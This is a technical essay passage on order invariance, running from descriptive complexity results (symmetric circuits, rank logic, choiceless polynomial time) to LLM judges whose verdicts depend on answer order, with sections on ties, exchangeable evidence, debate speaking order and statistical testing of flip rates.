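Anderson and Dawar reached the same boundary by studying circuits. A Boolean circuit combines inputs that are 0 or 1 through a network of gates. Its output may be order-invariant even if its wiring is not. For example, a circuit can compute whether an odd number of three inputs are 1 by combining x₁ with x₂ and then the result with x₃. The output is the same in every order, but swapping x₁ and x₃ changes the wiring, because no gate combines x₃ with x₂ directly. In a symmetric circuit, reordering the inputs must also leave the wiring unchanged. Such a circuit could connect every input to three gates, which check whether at least one, at least two and at least three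 inputs are 1, and then combine the results.

In 2014 Anderson and Dawar proved that symmetric circuits of polynomial size, with gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1, compute exactly the properties that fixed-point logic with counting expresses, provided a program can generate the circuits efficiently. No such family of circuits can separate all the graphs of Cai, Fürer and Immerman. Polynomial-size circuits with asymmetric wiring can, and their output is still invariant. The difficulty with these graphs therefore comes from requiring every step to be symmetric, rather than only the answer.

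Rank logic is an attempt to close the gap by adding linear algebra. A system of linear equations has a solution exactly when attaching the right-hand sides to the coefficient matrix as an extra column does not increase its rank. Rearranging rows or columns does not change the rank, so a logic can include a rank operator without introducing an order. This operator is enough to separate the 1992 graphs. In 2021 Lichter proved that rank logic still cannot express some polynomial-time properties, using a version of the construction with arithmetic modulo powers of two. Modulo 4, for example, 2 × 2 = 0, so division by 2 is impossible and the usual theory of rank, which requires division, does not apply.

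### Every choice at once

*Choiceless Polynomial Time* (Blass, Gurevich and Shelah, 1999) defines a more powerful way to compute without choosing between indistinguishable elements. An earlier version (1997) describes the idea as replacing arbitrary choice with parallel execution. Where an ordinary program would pick one element, a choiceless program continues with all of them. It can build sets of elements, sets of those sets and so on, but the total number of steps and sets must stay polynomial in the size of the structure.

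The limit on size matters because a program that builds one set must also build every set that looks the same. From 40 identical elements, it can build all 780 pairs, but to build one set of 20 it would have to build all 138 billion or so. The number of half-size sets grows faster than any polynomial in the number of elements. Without an added counting operation, choiceless programs can't determine whether a bare set has an even number of elements.

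A small unordered part causes no difficulty if the rest of the structure is large. Eight elements have 40,320 possible orders, so in a structure with 40,320 elements a choiceless program can try them all within its resource limits. A developer can likewise try every order of a short list of answers.

Dawar, Richerby and Rossman (2006), in *Choiceless polynomial time, counting and the cai-fürer-immerman graphs*, proved that choiceless programs can answer the query that Cai, Fürer and Immerman had used against counting logic. Sets can record whether a number of swaps is odd without naming anything. From two pairs {a, a′} and {b, b′}, a program can build

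M = {{a, b}, {a′, b′}} and M′ = {{a, b′}, {a′, b}}.

Swapping the members of one pair exchanges M and M′, while swapping the members of both pairs leaves M and M′ unchanged. M and M′ therefore form a new pair, which the program can combine with a third pair in the same way, and so on. Each step adds only a few sets but nests them more deeply. Dawar and colleagues showed that no program with a fixed limit on nesting can answer the query.

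For two decades after that, choiceless polynomial time with counting was a leading candidate for expressing every polynomial-time property. Pago's lecture slides, *Choiceless Polynomial Time* (2025), included it in a chart of the logics below polynomial time and of the remaining candidates. OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematical results ruled it out. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to that release, lists the result as "Separating choiceless counting from polynomial time and witnessed choice", so there are polynomial-time properties that choiceless programs with counting cannot express.

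Witnessed choice, the stronger method in the title, lets a program pick one element from a set if it also supplies symmetries of the structure that exchange the elements of that set. The pick can't affect the answer, since every other pick would lead to an identical situation. This is useful for the graphs with crossed edges, where the two members of a pair are often interchangeable but a program has to name one of them 0 before it can calculate.

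The new result may leave open a narrower claim, that choiceless polynomial time expresses exactly the polynomial-time constraint problems over a finite set of values, such as equations modulo 2. *Graph Homomorphisms and Universal Algebra* (2026) lists proving this as an open problem. The separation would refute the claim only if it used a constraint problem of that kind.

### The question of a logic for polynomial time

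All these attempts address whether a logic can capture polynomial time without an order, a question that Blass and colleagues state in their paper. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (2026) defines capture as an exact match, so the logic's sentences must define exactly the properties that a program can check in polynomial time. A program must also be able to recognise the sentences and turn each one into a polynomial-time algorithm. By the Immerman–Vardi theorem, the order-invariant sentences of least fixed point logic define the right properties, but no program can recognise which sentences are order-invariant. Gurevich conjectured that no logic meets both requirements.

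A proof of the conjecture that no logic captures polynomial time without an order would also prove that P and NP differ. Existential second-order logic captures NP without an order, by Fagin's theorem, so if P and NP were equal, it would capture polynomial time as well. The reverse does not hold. *A Bisimulation-Invariance-Based Approach to the Separation of Polynomial Complexity Classes* (2026) points out that a single problem in NP but not in P would separate the classes, whether or not there is a logic for P.

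A logic that captures polynomial time would exist if a polynomial-time algorithm could compute a canonical form of every graph. A canonical form of a graph is a copy with numbered vertices that is the same for every graph isomorphic to it. Each sentence of the logic could then be a polynomial-time program that first runs this algorithm and has a stated limit on its running time. Every such program would be order-invariant, and anyone could check that it has the right form. *Subgroup Accessibility in Group Order Logic* (2026) gives a version of this for restricted classes, in which a logic at least as strong as fixed-point logic with counting captures polynomial time on any class of structures for which it can define canonical forms.

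The question was still open in the autumn of 2026, although AI systems had by then settled many old problems. The September paper on group order logic reports that no known logic captures polynomial time on all finite structures. OpenAI's release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, but none of the titles in the *OpenAI Math Collection* settles the question. The release can't have contained a proof of Gurevich's conjecture, because such a proof would separate P from NP, and Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that none of the results brought that separation any closer.

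*Insignificant Choice Polynomial Time* (2020), which adds a restricted form of choice to choiceless programs, claims to refute the conjecture. Specialists do not seem to have accepted the refutation, since the two papers from January and September 2026 still treat the question as open.

### Random numbers in place of an order

A practical way for graph networks to get past the limit of colour refinement is to give each vertex a random number before the first layer. If there are N equally likely numbers, the probability that at least two of n vertices share a number is at most n(n − 1)/(2N), which is about 0.5% for 100 vertices and a million numbers. When all the numbers differ, their values order the vertices.

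Each vertex collects its neighbours' numbers in the first layer and the numbers those neighbours have collected in the second. After two layers, a vertex in the ring has five different numbers, while a vertex in the triangles has only three. The network can therefore separate two graphs that it could not separate at any depth without the numbers.

Grohe determined how much random numbers add to graph neural networks with a fixed number of layers and a size that grows polynomially with the graph, allowing a separate network for each graph size. Without random numbers, these networks compute exactly the vertex properties that a counting version of first-order logic can express when its quantifiers range only over neighbours. One such property is having more red neighbours than blue ones.

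If the networks can use random numbers, and a total over all the vertices in every layer, they compute exactly the properties in TC⁰. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are 1. A network counts as computing a property if it is right with a probability of at least 3/4 on every graph.

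The proof uses order-invariant definability. On ordered graphs, first-order logic with counting and fixed tables of facts about numbers expresses exactly the properties in TC⁰. A property of unordered graphs is therefore in TC⁰ exactly when some such formula defines it using an order and gives the same answer under every order. The random numbers supply an order, and any order works because the formula is order-invariant. It is not known what these networks can compute without the total over all vertices.

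A graph network that uses random numbers is invariant only in distribution, so two runs on the same graph can give different answers. A majority vote over several runs makes this less likely. If each run is right with probability 3/4, the majority of 11 independent runs is right about 97% of the time. Repetition helps because the network draws a new order on each run, unlike a judge that receives the same prompt again, and Grohe's condition guarantees that most orders lead to the right answer.

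### Why lists of texts are different

None of these barriers explains why language models change their verdicts when the order of the answers changes. This is an inference from the results above, not a theorem about language models, but each step is easy to check.

The items in a judging prompt are texts, so any two different items have an alphabetical order that doesn't depend on their slots in the prompt. An item's place in the sorted list is one more than the number of items that precede it alphabetically. A program can count these for all the items at the same time, so sorting needs neither many steps nor any arbitrary choice. The sorted list is a canonical form of the items, whereas nobody knows how to compute a canonical form quickly for every graph.

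For lists of different texts, sorting therefore settles the question of a logic for polynomial time. Any polynomial-time program becomes order-invariant if it sorts its input first. A program that is already order-invariant gives the same answers with this step added, so programs that sort first can compute every order-invariant verdict that a polynomial-time program can. Colour refinement also distinguishes all the items in such a list before its first round, if each item's starting colour is its own text.

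A judge could thus be order-invariant with almost no extra computation, so its flips must come from something other than the computation required, such as its architecture or training. Even the near-identical stories on which judges often flipped differ somewhere in their wording, so they can be sorted.

The barriers apply again when a judge's only information about the items is how they are related. Suppose a prompt describes friendships among six anonymous accounts and asks whether they form one group or two. The names are arbitrary, so the right answer doesn't depend on how they were assigned. Sorting by name gives a different order for each assignment, so the judge is in the same position as a program that receives an ordered graph.

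### Near-duplicates and paraphrases

The argument depends on the texts being different. A difference of a single comma is enough, because the two answers still have a definite alphabetical order. Two identical answers have no such order, but the sorted list is the same whichever comes first.

But small changes in wording can move an item a long way in the sorted list. "Buses cut traffic" comes before "Trams cut traffic", but "With buses, traffic falls" comes after it. If a judge favours the first slot and rates the two claims about equally, it will pick buses with the first wording and trams with the second. Sorting stops the judgement from depending on the original order, but the slot bias now makes it depend on wording.

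A workable rule for how a judge scores near-duplicates would have to allow small differences in score. If texts that differ by one letter always had to get the same score, then any two texts of the same length would too, because a chain of one-letter changes connects them. "Cat" and "dog", for example, are connected through "cot" and "dot".

Paraphrases do not have this problem if "means the same as" is a true equivalence, so that two paraphrases of one text are always paraphrases of each other. A judge could then replace each answer with a standard wording and sort the results. The standard wording must be the same for all paraphrases of an answer and different for answers with different meanings. Alphabetical order does not provide such a wording, and no known program can produce one for ordinary language.

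For some texts, finding the standard wording is at least as hard as the graph problem. Suppose two descriptions of friendship networks count as paraphrases if they differ only in the names and the order of the sentences. They are then paraphrases exactly when their graphs are isomorphic, so a program that found the standard wording would also compute canonical forms of graphs. A judge could avoid this and still be invariant by scoring each network only on features that renaming can't change, such as how many friends each person has. But a judge that used only those counts would give the same score to a ring of six friends and to two separate groups of three, because everyone has two friends in both networks.

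## When order invariance can be required and when it cannot

Ignoring the order of a list of different texts takes almost no extra computation, so whether a judge should do it depends on the task. The requirement applies to a task together with a set G of rearrangements that leave its right answer unchanged. If f(x) is the slot the judge names for the list x, the judge meets the requirement when

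f(πx) = πf(x)

for every list x in the task and every π in G. For a judge that samples its replies, the two sides must have the same probabilities.

G need not contain every rearrangement. If the last of four options is "none of the above", only the first three can be reordered, so G contains 6 of the 24 rearrangements.

Requiring order invariance of a model as a whole makes little sense, because the same model may need the order for one task and not for another. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues showed this with Qwen2.5-7B in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025). Without changing the weights or the text, they renumbered the tokens so that every example in the prompt started from the same position. On a prediction task where the order of the examples carried no information, this cut the variance between orders to about a twentieth and raised the log loss only from 0.616 to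 0.636. On a task where the first example had a special role, the same change raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660.

### Order that carries meaning

Alur and colleagues include the premises of a deduction among the lists whose order should not matter. Order does matter in a finished proof, where each line may rely on the ones before it, and in a diary without dates, where only the order shows what happened first.

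When the order of items carries information, a developer can often put that information in the items themselves. For example, if every diary entry has a date, the order of the entries adds no information, and a model should give the same answer however they are listed.

It is less clear whether a judge should ignore the order of ranked search results. Shuffling them does not change which document is best, so a perfect judge could ignore the ranking, but an imperfect judge may do better by using it. Suppose a judge can't separate two documents by their content, and the search engine puts the better one first 70% of the time. The judge will pick the better document 70% of the time by following the engine's order, but only half the time by guessing. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) studies data in which an input and its rearranged version are not equally likely, and warns that treating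 the two alike may discard useful information.

Whether to use such a ranking depends on the purpose. A person searching for a fact probably wants the judge to use it, while an employer who asks for a second opinion on a recruiter's shortlist may want the judge to ignore the recruiter's order. Writing "search rank 1" into a document's text preserves its rank and still lets the program shuffle the list.

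Some test questions contain options that refer to other options. Suppose a question asks which numbers are prime, and the options are

A. 7
B. 9
C. 11
D. both A and C.

Moving the last option to the top gives

A. both A and C
B. 7
C. 9
D. 11.

After the options are reordered, "Both A and C" refers to itself and to 9, so the question no longer has a right answer. A program can repair the option by updating the letters to "both B and D" or by writing "both 7 and 11". Without the repair, a model that changes its answer may have read the question correctly.

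Options such as "all of the above" or "none of the above" can't explain most of the flips in multiple-choice tests. Hanna and Feng found such options in 78 of their 1,140 MMLU questions, or 6.8%. GPT-4.1 mini was the most stable of their four models on MMLU, and even if its answers to all 78 questions had flipped, about two-thirds of its flips would have come from other questions.

These 78 questions are harder for methods that show the model one option at a time. The table compares accuracy on them when one prompt listed all the options and when the model scored each option in a separate prompt.

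| Model | Whole list visible | Each option scored alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.6% | 53.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.7% | 46.2% |

Scoring each option alone lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 percentage points, because a model can't judge "all of the above" without seeing the other options. On 15 similar questions from ARC-Challenge, three of the four models did equally well either way, but 15 questions are too few to be strong evidence.

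The loss comes from hiding the other options, not from order invariance itself. The meaning of an option such as "all of these" depends on which other options are in the list but not on their order. A method that shows the model the whole list in every order and averages the results can handle such an option and still be invariant.

### Speaking order in a debate

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Swapping the two sides changes more than their order, even though they look like two items in a list.

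Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. The two sides took turns giving an opening, an argument and a rebuttal, so the second side could reply to each of the first side's speeches and had the last word. Swapping the two sides' speeches in the transcript would put some replies before the speeches they answer. If the debaters instead exchanged roles and wrote new speeches, the judge would read a different debate. A different verdict could then be due to better arguments and would not show that the judge is order-sensitive.

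In the study, 369 people each judged one debate. They identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a substantial order effect.

The design does not support so firm a conclusion, because each story used only one speaking order. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the comparison is between different stories. The culprits may have been easier to identify in the two stories where that side spoke first.

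The figures fit an advantage for the first speaker. When the side accusing the innocent suspect spoke first, judges sided with it 59% of the time (100% minus 41%), so the opening side won about 60% of the time whether or not it was right. But with only four stories, the opening side may by chance have accused the more suspicious-looking suspect. Running each story in both speaking orders would help separate the two explanations.

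A debate can still treat the two sides equally. The organiser can run it twice with the roles exchanged and combine the verdicts. Alternatively, each debater can write their speech for a round without seeing the opponent's speech for that round. Neither speech then answers the other, so it is reasonable to require that the judge's verdict stay the same when the two are swapped within the round.

### Identical answers

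A deterministic judge that has to name a slot cannot be equivariant when the two answers are identical. Let f be the judge, let x = (X, X), and let π swap the two slots. The swap leaves the prompt unchanged, so πx = x and f(πx) = f(x). Equivariance also requires f(πx) = πf(x), so f(x) would have to equal πf(x). But π exchanges the slots, so neither slot satisfies this equation.

*Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) gives the general rule that the output of an equivariant function has at least the symmetry of its input. An equivariant judge therefore cannot name one of two identical answers, because that would break the symmetry between them. With more than two items, this matters only if the judge would choose one of the duplicates.

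Even when both slots contain the same text, the choice between them matters if the verdict determines which author gets credit. If two models on a leaderboard both reply "42", a judge that picks slot 1 gives the win to whichever model's answer was placed first.

Declaring a tie solves the problem, because a tie stays a tie when the answers are swapped. The other solution is to choose at random. If the judge names slot 1 with probability p, invariance in distribution requires p = 1 − p, so p must be one half. *Equivariant Flow Matching for Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcation Problems* (2025) uses the same idea in physics. A straight beam under pressure may buckle left or right. Either outcome breaks the symmetry, but a prediction that gives each a probability of one half preserves it.

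The method in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) combines both solutions. The judge compares each pair in both orders and may return "no preference". If the two verdicts disagree, the program picks a winner at random. The result is invariant in distribution even if the judge always picks the first candidate shown, although every winner is then chosen at random.

If a judge changes its choice when two answers are swapped, that is poor evidence that the answers are equally good. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) examined ties in which four calls to a judge, covering both orders, split evenly between the answers. With random sampling turned off, a Qwen judge produced 929 such ties, and in 905 of them it picked the answer shown first on all four calls.

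Forcing a choice also hides how many real ties there are. Suppose human raters who can't declare a tie choose answer X over answer Y on 60% of pairs. They may truly prefer X on 60% of pairs and Y on 40%. Or they may prefer X on 40% and Y on 20%, and split the remaining 40%, which are ties, evenly. *BayesJudge* (2026) proves that no amount of forced-choice data can separate such cases, so the raters need a tie option.

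Checking that a judge declares a tie on identical answers is a useful minimum test, but a judge that passes may still be order-sensitive on other pairs. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges two copies of the same plain answer in both orders, and every verdict was a tie. The same judges' verdicts depended on the order when only one answer displayed citations.

Scoring each answer separately guarantees equal scores for identical answers, but it also produces many ties between answers that differ in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. When it compared pairs directly and was allowed to declare a tie, it did so for 3.9% of them. On 3,662 pairs with tied scores but one better answer, direct comparison almost always picked a winner,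 and it was right 78.5% of the time. Direct comparison therefore recovers much of the information lost in separate scoring, but its result can depend on the order in which the answers are presented.

A rule then has to break the ties. Hanna and Feng used a hash of the tied options, which preserves invariance because it depends on the options' content and not on their positions. But the hash's result is arbitrary, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU could have ranged from 59.6%, if every tie had gone against the right answer, to 78.3%, if every tie had gone in its favour.

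### Evidence read in sequence

Models also read lists of evidence, such as test results or witness statements, and form a belief from the whole. Probability theory gives a condition under which the order should not matter. Observations z₁, …, zₙ are exchangeable if every order has the same probability:

P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z_π(1), …, z_π(n)) for every rearrangement π.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) summarises this as the order of the observations conveying no information.

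Suppose someone picks one of two urns by tossing a coin. In urn R, 70% of the balls are red and the rest are blue, and in urn B, 30% are red. They then draw balls from the chosen urn, putting each one back. By Bayes' rule, every red ball multiplies the odds in favour of urn R by 7/3 and every blue ball multiplies them by 3/7. After two reds and one blue the odds are

7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3,

which is a probability of 70%. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the final belief does not depend on when the blue ball appeared. The beliefs along the way do. After one ball, the probability of urn R is 70% if the ball was red and 30% if it was blue.

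The draws are exchangeable but not independent, because drawing a red ball makes urn R more likely and so makes another red ball more likely. The probability of red is 50% on the first draw and 58% on the second if the first was red. Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, every infinite exchangeable sequence can be described in the same way, as independent draws from a source that the observer doesn't know for certain.

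If the source of the evidence changes over time, a Bayesian's final belief should depend on the order of the evidence. Successive temperatures of 10, 12 and 14 degrees suggest a different forecast from 14, 12 and 10. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) names time series as the obvious case of data that are not exchangeable. A developer therefore has to judge how the evidence came about before requiring order invariance.

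Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested indirectly whether language models behave like Bayesians when they learn from examples in the prompt (in-context learning). They checked for a property that exchangeable predictions must have. Suppose a model has read the outcomes of 50 patients in a trial. Its average prediction for patient 51 should equal its average prediction for patient 100, even if it first makes up the outcomes of the patients in between, because made-up outcomes contain no new information.

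"Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian? A Martingale Perspective" reports tests of models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 for the martingale property, which requires that a model's predictions stay the same on average as it generates more data and conditions on it. After 50 simulated yes-or-no outcomes, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but failures were more common when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, most models failed even over the shorter continuations. Any model that fails cannot be making exchangeable predictions. Models that pass may still be sensitive to order, because the martingale property is weaker than exchangeability and the test never reordered the observations.

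Chlon and colleagues argued that the size of the failure matters more than its existence. They measured it by how much averaging the predictions over orders lowers the log loss, compared with using a single order. For the earlier hypothetical judge with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, averaging lowers the loss from 0.857 to 0.598, a reduction of 0.259.

The measured reductions in loss were much smaller. When Qwen2.5-7B answered MMLU questions after eight worked examples, averaging over 16 orders of the examples lowered the loss by 0.0023. On questions with retrieved evidence, averaging over orders of the evidence lowered the loss per token by 0.104 for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. Order still affected some individual answers, even where the average reduction was small. The averaged prediction was wrong on 359 of the MMLU questions, and on 40 of these the model had ranked the right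 answer first in at least one order.

Newer models show small average order effects. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models ten experimental results, one strongly supporting a biological hypothesis and nine neutral, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. They put the strong result in position 1, 4, 7 or 10 and kept the others in the same sequence.

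The researchers measured the effect in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which adding 10 decibans multiplies the odds by ten. Putting the strong result first changed GPT-5.6 Sol's belief by −0.03 decibans on average, which is indistinguishable from zero, and Claude Opus 5's by −0.27. Starting from a belief of 50%, a change of 0.27 decibans is about 1.6 percentage points. The largest effect was +1.01 decibans, or nearly 6 points. It came from a classifier that the researchers had trained on the task and that made the most accurate forecasts of any model, so accurate forecasts don't guarantee order invariance.

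These are averages of signed changes, so increases on some hypotheses can cancel decreases on others. GPT-5.6 Sol's result rules out a large general preference for early evidence, but the model's individual beliefs may still have changed.

Training may make models less sensitive to order on narrow tasks. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied a version of Gemma 2 9B that Qiu and colleagues had trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the user preferred. It agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, and shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change that rate. A version trained on the users' true choices agreed with the assistant only 69% of the time, but shuffling made no significant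 difference to its rate either, so resistance to shuffling did not require Bayesian training. As with accuracy by letter, individual recommendations could have changed even though the overall rate was stable.

*Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared a language model with a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for estimating an unknown function from measurements. Given the same measurements in different orders, the Gaussian process always reached the same final estimate, but the language model could reach different ones.

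### Testing and proof

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary first-order sentence is order-invariant, because the answer depends on finite structures of every size. Checking a language-model judge on one question is much easier. A question with n options has n! orders, so 24 runs are enough to check a deterministic model on a four-option question. Because a model has a maximum prompt length, the number of possible prompts is finite, and checking them all is possible in principle but would take far too many runs in practice.

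Testing only swaps of neighbouring options can miss order sensitivity. A series of such swaps can produce any order, so a model that never changes its choice under a neighbouring swap, on any list, is invariant. But on a single four-option question, the original order and its three neighbouring swaps cover only 4 of the 24 possible orders, and the model could still change its choice in any of the other 20.

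A single verdict that changes when the order changes proves that a deterministic judge is not invariant. If the judge samples its replies, the change may be noise, so the tester has to compare how often verdicts change after reordering with how often they change when the same prompt is repeated. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, made this comparison with ten models that rated 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. They reversed the scale so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative", and changed the worked examples to match.

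With sampling off, reversing the scale changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of the ratings, depending on the model. With sampling on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same ratings when it received the same prompt twice, but changed 10.5% of them when the scale was reversed. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 16.0% of its ratings when the prompt was repeated and 21.0% when the scale was reversed, a difference that could be due to chance.

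Four of the ten models showed no significant difference between repetition and reversal. Wang and colleagues rightly do not conclude that these models are invariant, since noise can hide an order effect. However, they assume that any change with sampling off comes from the order. Commercial services can return different answers to the same prompt even with sampling off, so repeating the prompts in that condition too would have strengthened the evidence.

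When a test finds no flips, it limits how common flips can be. Suppose the judge flips on a share p of all questions of some kind. The probability of seeing no flips on N independently chosen questions is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true flip rate were higher than this, a test without flips would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. With 300 questions and no flips, the flip rate is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions. If 3 of 300 questions flip, the upper limit is about 2.6%.

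No verdict changed when Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 prompts. This limits each judge's rate of random changes to about 3%, well below the 19% or more of verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the answers.

The limit applies only to the orders tested. If the test only rotated the options, the judge may still flip when two wrong options trade places. The questions must also be independent, so ten rewordings of each of 30 questions do not count as 300 questions. They must also resemble the questions the judge will face in use. Flips are most common between answers of similar quality, so a test made of easy pairs may find none even if the judge flips when comparing two strong answers. Even a flip rate of 1% would mean 10,000 order-dependent verdicts in a million.

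A proof based on how a system is built covers every question, including untested ones. Such a proof is possible if the system sorts the items, averages over all orders, or uses a network that never receives the order. The proof holds only for the rearrangements it describes, and only if the program matches its assumptions. For example, a prompt template that adds letters to the options reintroduces the order. Rounding can also break the guarantee, as Cheng and colleagues found.

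A developer with a proof therefore still needs to test for faults in the program or the arithmetic. A flip reveals such a fault, which the developer can then look for and fix. Without a proof, a developer can't claim that a judge is invariant, however many tests it has passed. They can only report an upper limit on the flip rate, along with the questions and orders they tested.
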